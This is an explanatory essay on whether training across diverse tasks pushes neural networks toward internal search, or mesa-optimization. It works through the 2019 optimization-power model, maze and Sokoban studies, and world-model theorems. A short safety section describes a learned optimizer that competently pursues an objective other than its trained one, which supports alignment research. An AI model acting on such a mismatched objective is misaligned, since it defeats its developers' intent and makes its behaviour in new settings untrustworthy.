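# Does training on many varied tasks push neural networks toward learned optimization?

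## The claim and the terms it uses

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called its parameters. Programmers choose a measure of success, and a training process, usually gradient descent, changes the parameters in small steps that improve the score. Training is therefore a search for parameter settings that score well. The trained network usually does no searching of its own. An image classifier, for example, turns pixels into a label by a fixed computation. Learned optimization, also known as mesa-optimization, occurs when the trained network itself searches among options, when it runs, for one that scores well on some internal objective.

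In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued that the more varied the training, the stronger the push toward networks that optimize. A network trained on a single maze can just store the turns. Storing the turns for a million mazes takes about a million times as much storage and doesn't help with a new maze. A general procedure for solving mazes takes the same storage however many mazes there are, and it works on new ones too. Training that favours good scores across all the mazes should therefore come to favour the procedure, and a procedure that can solve very different mazes is likely to be a search for a route. Hubinger and colleagues support the claim with a small formal model of how training effort is divided among cases.

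Few people would dispute that a network can't solve a million different mazes with a memorized list of turns, and has to work out the answer to each one. It is much harder to establish that the network does this by searching for the answer.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) restates the 2019 claim almost unchanged and applies it to any flexible model that learns by gradient descent, including one that learns to predict the next word of a text. The contrast between one maze and all mazes is older. *Neural network design for J function approximation in dynamic programming* (1998) noted that many researchers had trained networks on an individual maze. It aimed instead for a network that takes in a maze's layout and goal and produces a value for every open square. It left testing such a network on new mazes, after training on different ones, to future research.

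Even in the 2019 account, task variety is only one of the pressures toward learned optimization. Training on more games of tic-tac-toe creates no pressure toward search, because a few simple rules are enough to play it perfectly. A single maze could create that pressure if it is very long and training strongly favours compact networks, because a program that finds a path through any maze can be shorter than a list of the turns through that one.

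### Optimizers, heuristics and tasks

Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer, and their definition of an optimizer applies to both the training process and the network. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, strategies) for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none. Whether a network is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure, and its behaviour is at best indirect evidence.

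The main alternative to search is the heuristic, a learned rule that maps features of a situation to a response without comparing options. "At a fork, turn right" is a heuristic. A network can hold thousands of them, and together they can produce behaviour that looks deliberate.

A task is a goal or rule to be mastered, and an instance is one concrete case of it. If the task is solving mazes, each maze is an instance. Researchers differ in what they count. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) counted the levels of a simple video game. They made the levels by procedural generation, in which an algorithm produces as many as training requires. Others count rules or whole games. Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that their own count of instances is "somewhat vague", because it is unclear whether an environment that keeps its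 broad features but randomizes all its details has more instances than one with two very different families of similar cases.

The same problem affects task diversity, which covers both how many distinct tasks or instances training contains and how widely they differ. A thousand mazes from ten generators can be much more varied than a million from one generator, which may all be small and free of loops. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats breadth separately from the number of tasks, defining it as the size of the region of task space that training covers. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proposes another definition, based on low-dimensional subspaces, which are flat slices of a larger space.

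Adding tasks also makes the training set more likely to contain a close relative of the test task and, under a fixed training budget, leaves less practice for each task. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) describes nine extra models trained to separate these effects. Some were trained without the tasks closest to the test task. Others were trained on sixteen tasks for twice as long, so that each task got as much practice as in the eight-task runs. Without such controls, the benefit of one closely related task may be mistaken for an effect of diversity.

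### Five ways through one maze

In an example maze, the start is at the bottom left and a piece of cheese is at the top right. A corridor runs north from the start to a fork. The east branch looks promising but ends in a wall after six squares. The north branch runs up to the top edge and then along it to the cheese. A network that gets to the cheese could have learned any of five things.

1. Stored answers. The network holds a fixed sequence of moves, "north to the fork, north again, then east along the edge", and produces it whatever the input. This is all that training on one maze requires.

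2. Recognition of the task plus a stored answer. The network holds routes for many mazes. It identifies this one from some telltale pattern of walls, then replays the route that belongs to it.

3. Shared heuristics that transfer. The network keeps the wall on its right. At the fork it turns east, meets the dead end, comes back, and now the right-hand wall leads north to the cheese. It has walked twelve squares too many. But the same rule solves every maze without loops, including all those that training never contained.

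4. A learning procedure that works from context. On its first attempt the network goes east and fails. On its second attempt, with the first one still in its input or memory, it goes north. Its parameters have not changed in between. Improvement of this sort is in-context learning, and it can also cover cases where the rule itself is unknown, for example whether the cheese or a key earns the reward.

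5. Planning over predicted consequences. Before the first move the network traces both branches internally, predicts that the east one ends in a wall, and picks north. For this it needs a world model, information from which it can predict the effects of its actions, such as the fact that walls stop movement.

Researchers call stored answers and recognition memorizing solutions. Heuristics that transfer, learning from context and planning are generalizing solutions. They work out the answer from the information at hand, so they also handle unseen tasks of the same family. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, consistently move from memorizing to generalizing behaviour as task diversity rises. A network's task-diversity threshold is the number of training tasks at which it makes this switch.

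Planning meets the definition of learned optimization, but following a wall by a fixed rule does not. Learning from context is a disputed case. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that networks trained to learn within a task were the closest existing systems to mesa-optimization. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) discuss a later argument that transformers optimize when they fit a linear relationship to examples in their input, and object that this is not agentic behaviour. A network can also improve with experience by following a rule such as "avoid the branch that failed last time", which involves no search.

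Actual systems can combine several of the five. The strongest chess and Go programs of 2019, for example, used learned heuristics to guide a hand-written tree search. Hubinger and colleagues admit that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, so some networks will be borderline cases however the term is defined.

### What success on new mazes rules out

Researchers usually test generalization on held-out tasks, which they keep out of training. A network with a fixed list of turns fails on a held-out maze. A network that recognizes mazes also fails, because it either finds no match or finds a false one and replays the wrong route. Success therefore rules out only these two forms of memorizing, provided that the new mazes are not near-copies of the old ones. The wall follower also passes, although it never compares two routes.

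A trained network shows the same thing. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) examined DT-Net, a network that repeatedly applies one block of computation to a picture of a maze. It was trained on 9 by 9 mazes, and with 3,000 rounds of computation it solved every test maze of the same kind up to 99 by 99. On 98.8% of 143,000 test mazes, its output agreed with dead-end filling, a method that blocks off dead ends square by square until only the route remains. Each step of this method uses only one square and its neighbours, and no step compares routes, though the results could easily be mistaken for those of search.

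Dead-end filling cannot remove loops from a maze, because a loop has no dead ends to fill. DT-Net had the same weakness and left loops in its answers. But it had not learned dead-end filling exactly. All its training mazes started in a dead end, and when Knutson and colleagues allowed starts with several exits, its accuracy on 9 by 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, in cases that true dead-end filling would solve. Training on more mazes of the original kind would have added instances but not breadth, because they would all still have started in a dead end.

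A similar result comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained several kinds of network on generated levels and tested them on held-out ones. Their own recurrent network solved 99% of the held-out levels, and two standard image-processing designs solved 96% and 92%. Two designs whose structure imitates a planning algorithm solved only 57% and 56%. A network evidently does not need built-in planning machinery to score well on new levels. This does not show that the standard networks rely on heuristics, because training could have produced a planning procedure inside them.

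*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a clearer example of this ambiguity. Reinforcement learning is training by reward, and an agent is model-free if it has no separate component for predicting its environment. In these experiments, a model-free agent matched Skipper, an agent built to plan, only when every training episode brought a different task. The scores are consistent with two explanations. Heuristics may catch up with planning once training is varied enough, which would count against the 2019 claim, or the model-free agent may have learned to plan, which would support it.

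### Evidence that can separate heuristics, learning and planning

One test changes the goal or the rules after training. Suppose some corridors in the maze become one-way and the input marks them. A planner whose world model covers one-way corridors changes its route at once. A network that learns from context improves after a failure or two. A heuristic fitted to the old rule keeps giving the old response, but so does a planner with an outdated world model, so failure is harder to interpret than success.

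Moving the goal can also leave it unclear whether a network plans. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studies a network trained on mazes where the cheese was always within the top-right five-by-five squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network often still went to the top-right corner. Either a habit of heading up and right or competent planning toward the corner would explain this.

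A second approach is to give the network more time to compute. Guez and colleagues count benefiting from extra time as one sign of planning, and their agent solved more Sokoban levels when it could compute for longer before its first move. A heuristic applied only once would not benefit. But DT-Net improved greatly with more rounds of computation, and its method was close to dead-end filling. This approach can therefore distinguish repeated computation from a single pass, but it can't establish that the repeated computation is planning.

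The most direct evidence comes from inside the network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) ask whether a Sokoban agent's planning-like behaviour is "merely a result of complex learned heuristics". They count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They look for internal signals that predict the agent's later moves, follow how these signals develop, and then overwrite them to see whether the agent carries out the altered plan. In the maze above, that would mean finding the signal for "north at the fork", replacing it with "east", and watching whether the network walks into the dead end. If it does, the signal controls the action. Showing that the network had also compared the two branches would require evidence that it drops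 bad plans because of where they lead.

### Why the difference matters for safety

A network that optimizes may pursue an objective other than the one it was trained on. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and the training rewards don't distinguish the two. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it may navigate skilfully to the furniture. A collection of heuristics can also fail in new surroundings, but an optimizer can stay competent while pursuing the wrong objective. The mismatch need not be harmful. Taufeeque and colleagues, who regard their Sokoban network as a real mesa-optimizer, found that its internal values don't include the small penalty it received for each step in training, and they call the difference benign.

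## The 2019 argument and its model of optimization power

A network that searches and a network full of heuristics can behave identically on every training maze, so training scores alone don't determine which of them gradient descent will produce. Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the outcome then depends on other biases of the training process, such as a bias toward simple solutions. In their argument about task variety, he and his co-authors treat good performance as the result of a certain amount of selection, and compare the resources that selection takes when training does it with the resources it takes when the trained network does it.

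### Selection measured in bits

Hubinger and colleagues start from the hypothesis that consistently good performance in an environment always takes some minimum amount of optimization power. They measure this power in bits, where each bit halves the space of possibilities. A maze with ten forks in a row, each with a left and a right branch, has 1,024 possible routes. If only one route leads to the cheese, singling it out takes ten halvings. After nine halvings, two routes remain, and a network that picks either of them may still fail. If four routes lead to the cheese, eight halvings are enough. Guaranteeing good performance, even on average, therefore takes a minimum number of bits.

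The measure comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He ranks all possible outcomes by preference, finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one achieved, and takes the base-two logarithm of one divided by that fraction. If that fraction is one in a million, the result is about 20 bits, and if it is one in a trillion, about 40. Yudkowsky also notes that the amount of work optimization takes depends on where one counts it. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue did their work once, while the program has to optimize each game separately.

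Bits in this sense measure how good a result is, not how much work it took. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that the measure doesn't account for the number of trials. Hubinger and colleagues need to link work to results, so they assume that the bits training supplies are roughly proportional to the number of training steps. It isn't obvious how to count bits for gradient descent, which follows a slope and doesn't visibly halve a set of candidates. A commenter under *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the 2019 online post of this part of the paper, proposed calculating them from the share of all parameter settings that score at least as well as the trained network. Under that definition, each training step need not add the same number of bits.

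### Two places where selection can happen

Selection can happen during training, when gradient descent singles out a finely tuned network, or at run time, when the trained network singles out a good action. Developers in 2019 usually used far more computation to train a network than to run it. Hubinger and colleagues thought that this generally favoured selection during training, which would produce a network of well-tuned heuristics. They saw chess, Go and shogi as exceptions because the best programs for those games searched at run time, and they attributed this to the varied and branching nature of the games.

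Variety matters because training has to produce heuristics that work for any instance that might occur, while the trained network only needs a good action for the instance it is given. If that instance is entirely new, a network that searches can adjust to it immediately, whereas training can correct the network's policy only later. Hubinger and colleagues therefore describe a diverse environment as one where finding a good policy takes a very large amount of computation before the instance is known, and much less once it is known.

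The 2019 paper illustrates this with evolution. Natural selection has to spread its optimization power over every situation a plant may encounter, so the plant's responses stay simple. An animal with a nervous system can work out a response from what it perceives, and humans can find good policies in environments that none of their ancestors knew. The paper uses evolution both as an analogy and as proof that one optimization process can produce another. On the AXRP podcast, Hubinger added that thinking too much about humans can easily mislead, because humans are not machine-learning models.

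### The formula

The model has four quantities.

- N is the number of different instances in the environment. Each one requires a completely distinct policy.
- P is the total optimization power that training applies, in bits.
- x is the number of bits that the trained network applies in each instance when it runs.
- f(x) is the number of training bits it takes to produce a network capable of x bits.

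Producing the network's ability to search uses up f(x) of the training bits. The remaining P − f(x) go into tuning its policy directly. Because every instance needs its own policy, tuning for one instance does nothing for the others, and each instance gets only its share, (P − f(x))/N. The network's own x bits don't have to be shared out, since it can apply all of them to whichever instance it is in. The total for each instance is

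(P − f(x))/N + x.

Hubinger and colleagues assume that training arrives at the x that maximizes this total, subject to f(x) ≤ P.

Calculus gives the best value. If x rises by a small amount, the second term rises by the same amount. The first term falls by f′(x)/N times that amount, where f′(x) is the training cost of one additional runtime bit. The total stops growing when the loss equals the gain, which happens when

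f′(x) = N.

One more runtime bit adds one bit in each of the N instances, and matching it by tuning would take N training bits. It therefore makes sense to improve the network's search until the next runtime bit would take N training bits. The size of P doesn't appear in this condition, though it does limit how much search training can produce. The condition also assumes that each additional runtime bit takes more training bits than the one before. If each takes fewer, the best choice is either no search or as much as possible.

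In the formula, adding x bits of search gains x and loses f(x)/N, so some search is better than none if N is greater than f(x)/x, the average amount of training optimization needed per runtime bit. With x held fixed, the share from tuning shrinks toward zero as N grows, and the total approaches x. A reply in the comments under *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* gives this limit as the mathematical meaning of the claim that search comes to dominate in diverse environments.

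### Two cost curves

Hubinger and colleagues don't specify f, and the model's result depends heavily on it. Two invented versions of f, both with P = 10,000 bits, show this.

Suppose first that f(x) = 100x, so each runtime bit takes 100 training bits. With fewer than 100 instances, a runtime bit uses more optimization than it adds, so the best choice is no search. At exactly 100 instances, the amount of search makes no difference. Above 100, each runtime bit adds more than it uses, so the best x jumps to its limit of 100 bits, which takes the whole training budget.

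If f(x) = x², each runtime bit takes more training bits than the last. Then f′(x) = 2x, and setting this equal to N gives x = N/2. Search grows steadily with the number of instances until it reaches 100 bits at N = 200, where x² again uses all 10,000 training bits.

| Instances (N) | Bits per instance from tuning alone | Best x if f(x) = 100x | Total per instance | Best x if f(x) = x² | Total per instance |
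|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,002.5 |
| 50 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 25 | 212.5 |
| 100 | 100 | anything from 0 to 100 | 100 | 50 | 125 |
| 200 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The model is therefore compatible with either a sudden switch to search or a gradual increase in search. The second curve has no threshold, and a small amount of search is worthwhile even with ten instances.

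The totals also fall as the environment becomes more diverse, but search keeps them from falling below 100 bits. If good performance took 300 bits per instance, no split of the budget would achieve it with 1,000 instances. That would require more training or search that used less of the budget. Diversity makes search the better use of a given budget, even when that budget is too small for good performance.

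When Hubinger was asked in 2021 how often trained networks are learned optimizers, he said he had no idea, but guessed that most were not. He thought that OpenAI Five, a set of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level, probably consisted of many heuristics with little search. Under the 2019 model, search may have required too much optimization power for training to produce it at the time, or the game may have contained fewer distinct instances than it seemed to.

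### Limits on the network's search

Hubinger and colleagues note that the computation available to a network when it runs limits x. If x can be at most 30 bits and each bit uses 100 training bits, a network trained on 200 instances does best with 30 bits of search and 35 bits of tuning, so it relies on search and heuristics almost equally. According to the paper, penalizing running time favors heuristics further because it rewards working things out in advance.

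The formula also assumes that every runtime bit is fully useful. A commenter under the online post objected that search generalizes well only if the system can accurately determine its options, their consequences and the value of those consequences. AlphaZero, the program that plays chess, Go and shogi, searches with a perfect simulator because its programmers supplied the rules. A network that has to learn the rules may have a faulty world model, and a search based on wrong predictions can efficiently select bad actions. If only half of the network's runtime bits helped, the threshold on the linear cost curve would double from 100 instances to 200.

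Gradient descent may also fail to find the best value of x because it moves in small steps, each of which has to improve the score at least approximately. Hubinger and colleagues say a search algorithm may bring no benefit until a large part of it is in place. They treat this as a separate question, which they call reachability.

In a third invented example, any search at all takes 5,000 training bits to set up, plus 50 for each runtime bit. With 150 instances, a network without search has about 67 bits per instance, and one with the full 100 bits of search has 100. But a network with 10 bits of search has only 40 in total, and search beats tuning alone only when it supplies more than 50 bits. Training that improves the network step by step could therefore stay at zero bits of search, even though full search would be much better.

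### When instances share structure

The assumption that each instance needs a completely distinct policy is much stronger than it looks. Mazes without loops don't satisfy it, because one wall-following rule solves all of them. A commenter under *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* raised the same problem using the example of pretraining, where developers first train a network on broad data so that it later learns specific tasks quickly. The commenter thought more tasks would make the general training more worthwhile, which is the opposite of what the model predicts. The commenter suggested that the tasks don't need distinct policies, and pointed out that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, did many tasks with the same policy of predicting text.

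Neither the paper nor the comments put this objection into the formula. The extension that follows is an illustration added here, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a fraction s of all tuning helps in every instance, and that the N instances divide the rest equally. If training spends T bits on tuning, each instance gets

sT + (1 − s)T/N.

This equals T divided by an effective number of instances,

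1/(s + (1 − s)/N),

which takes the place of N in the model. With s = 0 it is simply N. With s = 1, when all tuning is shared, it is 1 however many instances there are. For values in between it rises as N grows but never exceeds 1/s.

Even a little sharing has a large effect. With s = 0.05, a hundred instances count as about 17, a thousand count as just under 20, and no number of instances can count as more than 20. On the linear curve, search is worthwhile only when the effective count exceeds 100, so if s is 0.01 or more, search is never worthwhile, however many instances there are. On the quadratic curve with s = 0.05, the network does search, but search never contributes more than 10 bits, compared with about 495 from tuning.

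This version may overstate the case for heuristics, because it assumes that shared tuning stays equally useful as it accumulates, but knowledge that helps in every instance could run out. If the first 500 tuning bits helped in every instance and each later bit helped in only one, training would acquire those 500 bits first. Each additional bit of tuning would then be divided by N again, and on the linear curve search would be worth adding above 100 instances, as in the original model. The best network would have 500 shared bits and 95 bits of search.

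The outcome therefore depends on whether training keeps finding new shared heuristics after it has used the obvious regularities. If it does, more instances may never create much pressure toward search. If it runs out of them, the 2019 argument applies to whatever remains. The extension also implies that breadth matters more than the number of instances. A million more mazes from the same generator don't change s, but instances that have little in common with the old ones lower it. One commenter on the post went further and claimed that heuristics are enough for any level of performance, but later limited the claim to realistic tasks.

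### Whether search costs more in a more varied environment

The model also requires f to be independent, or nearly independent, of N. Hubinger and colleagues justify this in a footnote by saying that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same in any environment. For example, the same procedure for comparing routes can be used in different mazes.

A commenter under the post called this "blatantly false" unless "optimizer" means only something like AIXI, a theoretical agent that assumes almost nothing about its environment and needs unlimited computation. That definition would exclude humans. The commenter also argued that an efficient optimizer must contain domain knowledge, or it will repeat work that training has already done.

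The commenter gives two examples from computer science. No known method quickly solves every case of the satisfiability problem, which is to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, but the problem is easy if each clause contains at most two variables. Finding the longest path through a network of points is also hard in general, but easy if the connections have a direction and never form a loop. The fast methods exploit these restrictions, so each works only for its own family of problems. Training on many families might therefore have to produce many methods, or at least much more knowledge to guide a single one, in which case f would grow with N.

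Hubinger replied that f would certainly vary with the environment, but the question was how much. He suspected that environments differ mostly in how much optimization they require, and less in how hard it is to acquire a given amount. He also agreed to weaken the footnote, which had claimed independence and now claims only relative independence. The commenter replied that their intuition was quite strongly the opposite. Neither offered measurements, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

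The formula can at least show how much f can grow with N before the argument fails. If the number of training bits needed for each runtime bit rises in proportion to N, the two effects cancel and diversity doesn't affect whether search beats tuning. Slower growth weakens the argument less. Suppose that a runtime bit requires 10√N training bits, which is 100 at N = 100, as on the linear curve. Search still beats tuning above 100 instances. But with 10,000 instances, each runtime bit requires 1,000 training bits, so the budget of 10,000 is enough for only ten. That is still better than the one bit per instance that tuning alone would supply, but the search is much weaker than the original model predicts.

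This makes the objection most serious where instances differ in kind. New mazes of a familiar type add little to the knowledge a route-finder needs. Adding logic puzzles, card games and cookery could require separate knowledge of the options in each and where they lead, and would also reduce shared structure. Breadth may therefore make search more valuable while increasing the knowledge it requires.

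### What counts as an instance

Hubinger and colleagues deal with the vagueness of N by choosing one level of description and considering only what happens as diversity increases at that level while variety at all other levels stays constant. This shows in which direction the pressure changes, but it does not give a number for any real training set.

The model's prediction depends on N, the number of completely distinct policies that the environment demands. If a thousand mazes come from ten generators and each maze needs its own policy, N is 1,000, and on the linear cost curve the network should search as much as it can. If one policy can handle all the mazes from each generator, N is 10 and the network shouldn't search at all. Training mazes are easy to count, but the number of distinct policies depends on what the mazes have in common and which general rules a network can learn. An experiment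 that finds a change of behaviour at 1,000 training levels has therefore not measured N.

### The case for narrow tasks

Hubinger and colleagues call the model a toy with many questionable simplifying assumptions, and claim only that it roughly describes a pull toward learned optimization in sufficiently diverse environments. They infer that if diversity makes learned optimizers more likely, developers could make them less likely by keeping each system's training tasks highly restricted. They suggest that a developer could build many separate AI services that together offer the same abilities as one general system, and that this might remain competitive with other approaches.

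The strength of this inference depends on which curve is assumed. On the linear curve, keeping every system below 100 distinct instances removes any incentive to search. On the quadratic curve, going from 100 instances to 10 reduces the best amount of search from 50 bits to 5 but doesn't eliminate it. Restriction also doesn't address the separate argument that a bias toward short descriptions can favour search even when training contains a single maze.

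## What agents competent at many goals must know

The 2019 model of optimization power assumes that a network can predict what its actions will do. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem about where this ability could come from. If an agent pursues many different goals in one environment and comes close enough to the best possible success rate on all of them, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct how the environment responds to actions.

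The idea goes back at least to the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often take to mean that any good controller of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows much less, because its definition of a model includes even a policy that assigns the same action to every state.

### The setting and the bound

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. If the agent takes action a in state s, it arrives in state s′ with probability P, and these probabilities never change. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. One example is a maze with a slippery floor, where the squares are states, the moves are actions, and a move north works only 70% of the time.

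The simplest goal consists of something to reach and a time to reach it: now, at the next step or eventually. These goals can be combined into a sequence, such as "get the key, then open the door, then return to the start". The number of sub-goals in a sequence is its depth, which is three in this example. A goal can also include alternatives. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer. The depth of such a goal is the depth of its longest sequence.

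The agent picks each action without randomness, based on a goal and the history so far. The theorem describes its competence by a maximum goal depth n and a failure rate δ. If the best possible policy achieves a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The same δ has to hold for every goal of depth n or less.

From such an agent's choices one can then compute an estimate P̂ of any transition probability P, with an error of at most

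|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.105 at n = 51 and 0.033 at n = 501. Greater depth can make up for a poor success rate. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, still has a bound of 0.1 at n = 501. The bound is less informative for rare events. For P = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and n = 51, it is 0.021, about twice the probability, so the agent need not have learned that the event can happen at all.

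### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose that pushing a stiff door opens it with probability 0.3. The agent must first step left or right, then push the door ten times, returning to it after each push. It achieves its goal if it stepped left and the door opened at most k times, or if it stepped right and the door opened more than k times. The agent can't influence how often the door opens, so its first step shows which outcome it is set up to treat as more likely.

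The chance of at most two openings in ten pushes is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. An optimal agent therefore steps right when k is 0, 1 or 2, and switches to stepping left when k is 3. Dividing 3 by the ten pushes gives an estimate of 0.3. With δ = 0.1 the agent must still switch at 3, but with δ = 0.5 it could switch anywhere from 2 to 4. More pushes narrow this range. Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, because the first step counts as one sub-goal and each push adds two, one for reaching and pushing the door and one for the result.

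The theorem assumes competence at every goal up to depth n, but the proof needs only a small family of these bets for each transition. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so ten bets on each would make 20,000 goals. These are a tiny share of all possible goals, but they must cover every part of the environment that one wants to reconstruct.

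Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent needs no such model if it pursues only immediate results. When a goal must be met at the next step, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. In the extreme case where all actions have the same effect, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so even a perfect agent's choices give no information about them.

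### Tests on trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of experience. Raising the procedure's maximum depth setting for goals from 10 to 600 reduced the average error in the recovered probabilities from 0.171 to 0.155 for agents with 500 steps, and from 0.066 to 0.031 for agents with 10,000 steps. Deeper goals helped much less with the inexperienced agents, presumably because those agents' own knowledge was poor and more questioning could not correct it.

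Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's condition for any δ below 1. The average error nevertheless fell at about the rate the theorem predicts as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. A low average failure rate may therefore be enough in practice, at least in small environments.

These results provide little evidence about whether ordinary training produces a world model, because Richens and colleagues built one into the agents. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and chose its first action by comparing them. The procedure recovered this known model from the agents' choices alone. Applying it to networks without a built-in model would be a harder test.

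### Changing the environment instead of the goal

The theorem covers many goals within one fixed environment, such as a single maze, whereas the 2019 argument is about pursuing the same goal across many mazes. Treating a million separate mazes as one large environment doesn't make the theorem apply, because it requires every state to be reachable and an agent can't walk from one maze to another. The bound tightens as the goals get deeper, but not as more goals of the same depth are added.

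Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, had already proved a result for changing environments. They describe the world as a set of variables, some of which influence others. A causal model records these influences and their strengths, so it can be used to predict the effect of changing one of the variables. The agent observes some of the variables and makes a single decision. It must still decide well after the environment changes, without retraining. Each change alters one or more variables without reference to the others, for example by fixing a variable at some value. Changes can also occur at random with set probabilities.

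If an agent decides optimally under all such changes, its decisions are enough to recover the causal model of everything that affects its success, including variables it never observes. If its decisions fall slightly short of optimal, the recovered model is approximate. The model's error grows in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find near-optimal decisions.

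The method again relies on finding the point where a decision flips. Suppose 30% of doors are locked, and the agent has to guess whether a given door is. It should guess "unlocked". Now suppose the agent learns that someone has picked a random fraction q of all the doors, including those already locked, and made sure they are locked. The best guess changes to "locked" when q passes two sevenths, about 29%, because half of the doors are then locked. Anyone who sees the guess change at that point can calculate the original 30%.

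The theorem has several conditions:

- The decision must not affect the variables that determine success. This allows classification and prediction but excludes walking through a maze.
- Some change to the environment must alter the best decision.
- The agent must cope with changes to every variable in the environment. It is told what has changed, which makes its task easier, so Richens and Everitt argue that agents that have to find out for themselves need at least as much knowledge.
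- The result holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions have finely tuned probabilities, such as a variable that changes how much the outcome varies but never its average.

Richens and Everitt expected the theorem to hold without the first condition. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

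Coping with new environments takes more knowledge than coping with new goals. If a gate and a warning light always change together, an agent pursuing goals in that environment needs to know only how likely each combination is after each action. If someone may tamper with the light, the agent also needs to know whether the light controls the gate or the gate controls the light. Richens and colleagues use an abstract version of this case to show that the 2024 conditions require strictly more knowledge. This suggests that varied environments push agents more strongly toward a full world model than varied goals do. But Richens and Everitt caution that agents that need causal knowledge won't necessarily get it from training. If the training data can't reveal the causal structure, the agent can't learn it and will fail to generalize.

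### Randomness, hidden states and uneven skill

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that act at random, the result requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two sides of every bet achieves at least half of the best possible success rate and reveals nothing. The error bound is also looser than in the 2025 theorem. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.19 for goals of depth 51 and 0.046 for depth 501. For agents that never act at random, Cifuentes found simpler bets that need only two alternative sequences each and whose error shrinks faster as depth grows.

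Oddly, the result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it can never tell which one it is in. Cifuentes explains that the goals still refer to the true states, and an agent can achieve such a goal without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent in that environment would not need to know anything about the transition probabilities.

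Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gives a different argument, also based on bets, that requires good performance only on average over a range of tasks. He proves that when the agent can't see everything, it needs a memory that works like a set of beliefs about the hidden state. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* considers agents that aren't told which task they face, so any knowledge of the current environment has to be in their memory of what has happened so far. This setting is closer to in-context learning than the 2025 one, where the goal is part of the input.

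A more basic objection is that no realistic agent is equally good at everything. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that if an imperfect agent chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone, then for any δ below 1 there is some deep enough goal on which it does worse than δ allows. For these agents, one can't hold δ fixed and make the model as accurate as one likes by increasing n. Lu and colleagues instead examine one transition at a time, using only goals that depend on it. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, their bound is about 0.043 at n = 51, but it never falls below 0.031 for any n. Their procedure also takes the true probability as an input, so it can certify that an agent's choices fit a known transition but can't be used to discover an unknown one.

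This result suggests that an agent may have accurate knowledge of the few steps its success depends on, such as logging in to a website before buying something, but be wrong about much of the rest.

### From encoding a model to planning with it

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This is true in the sense that the policy of a competent enough agent will contain the information that a separate prediction component would have learned, even if developers train the agent without one. They also state that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much an optimal policy reveals about its environment, and likewise makes no claim about the form of any internal model.

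The gap is wide because the theorem depends only on behaviour. If engineers ran a planner on every goal, recorded all its choices in a table and gave the table to a second agent, that agent would behave exactly like the planner. The procedure would recover the same transition probabilities from it, even though it only looks up answers. As with the bottle cap, the search would have happened before the system went into use.

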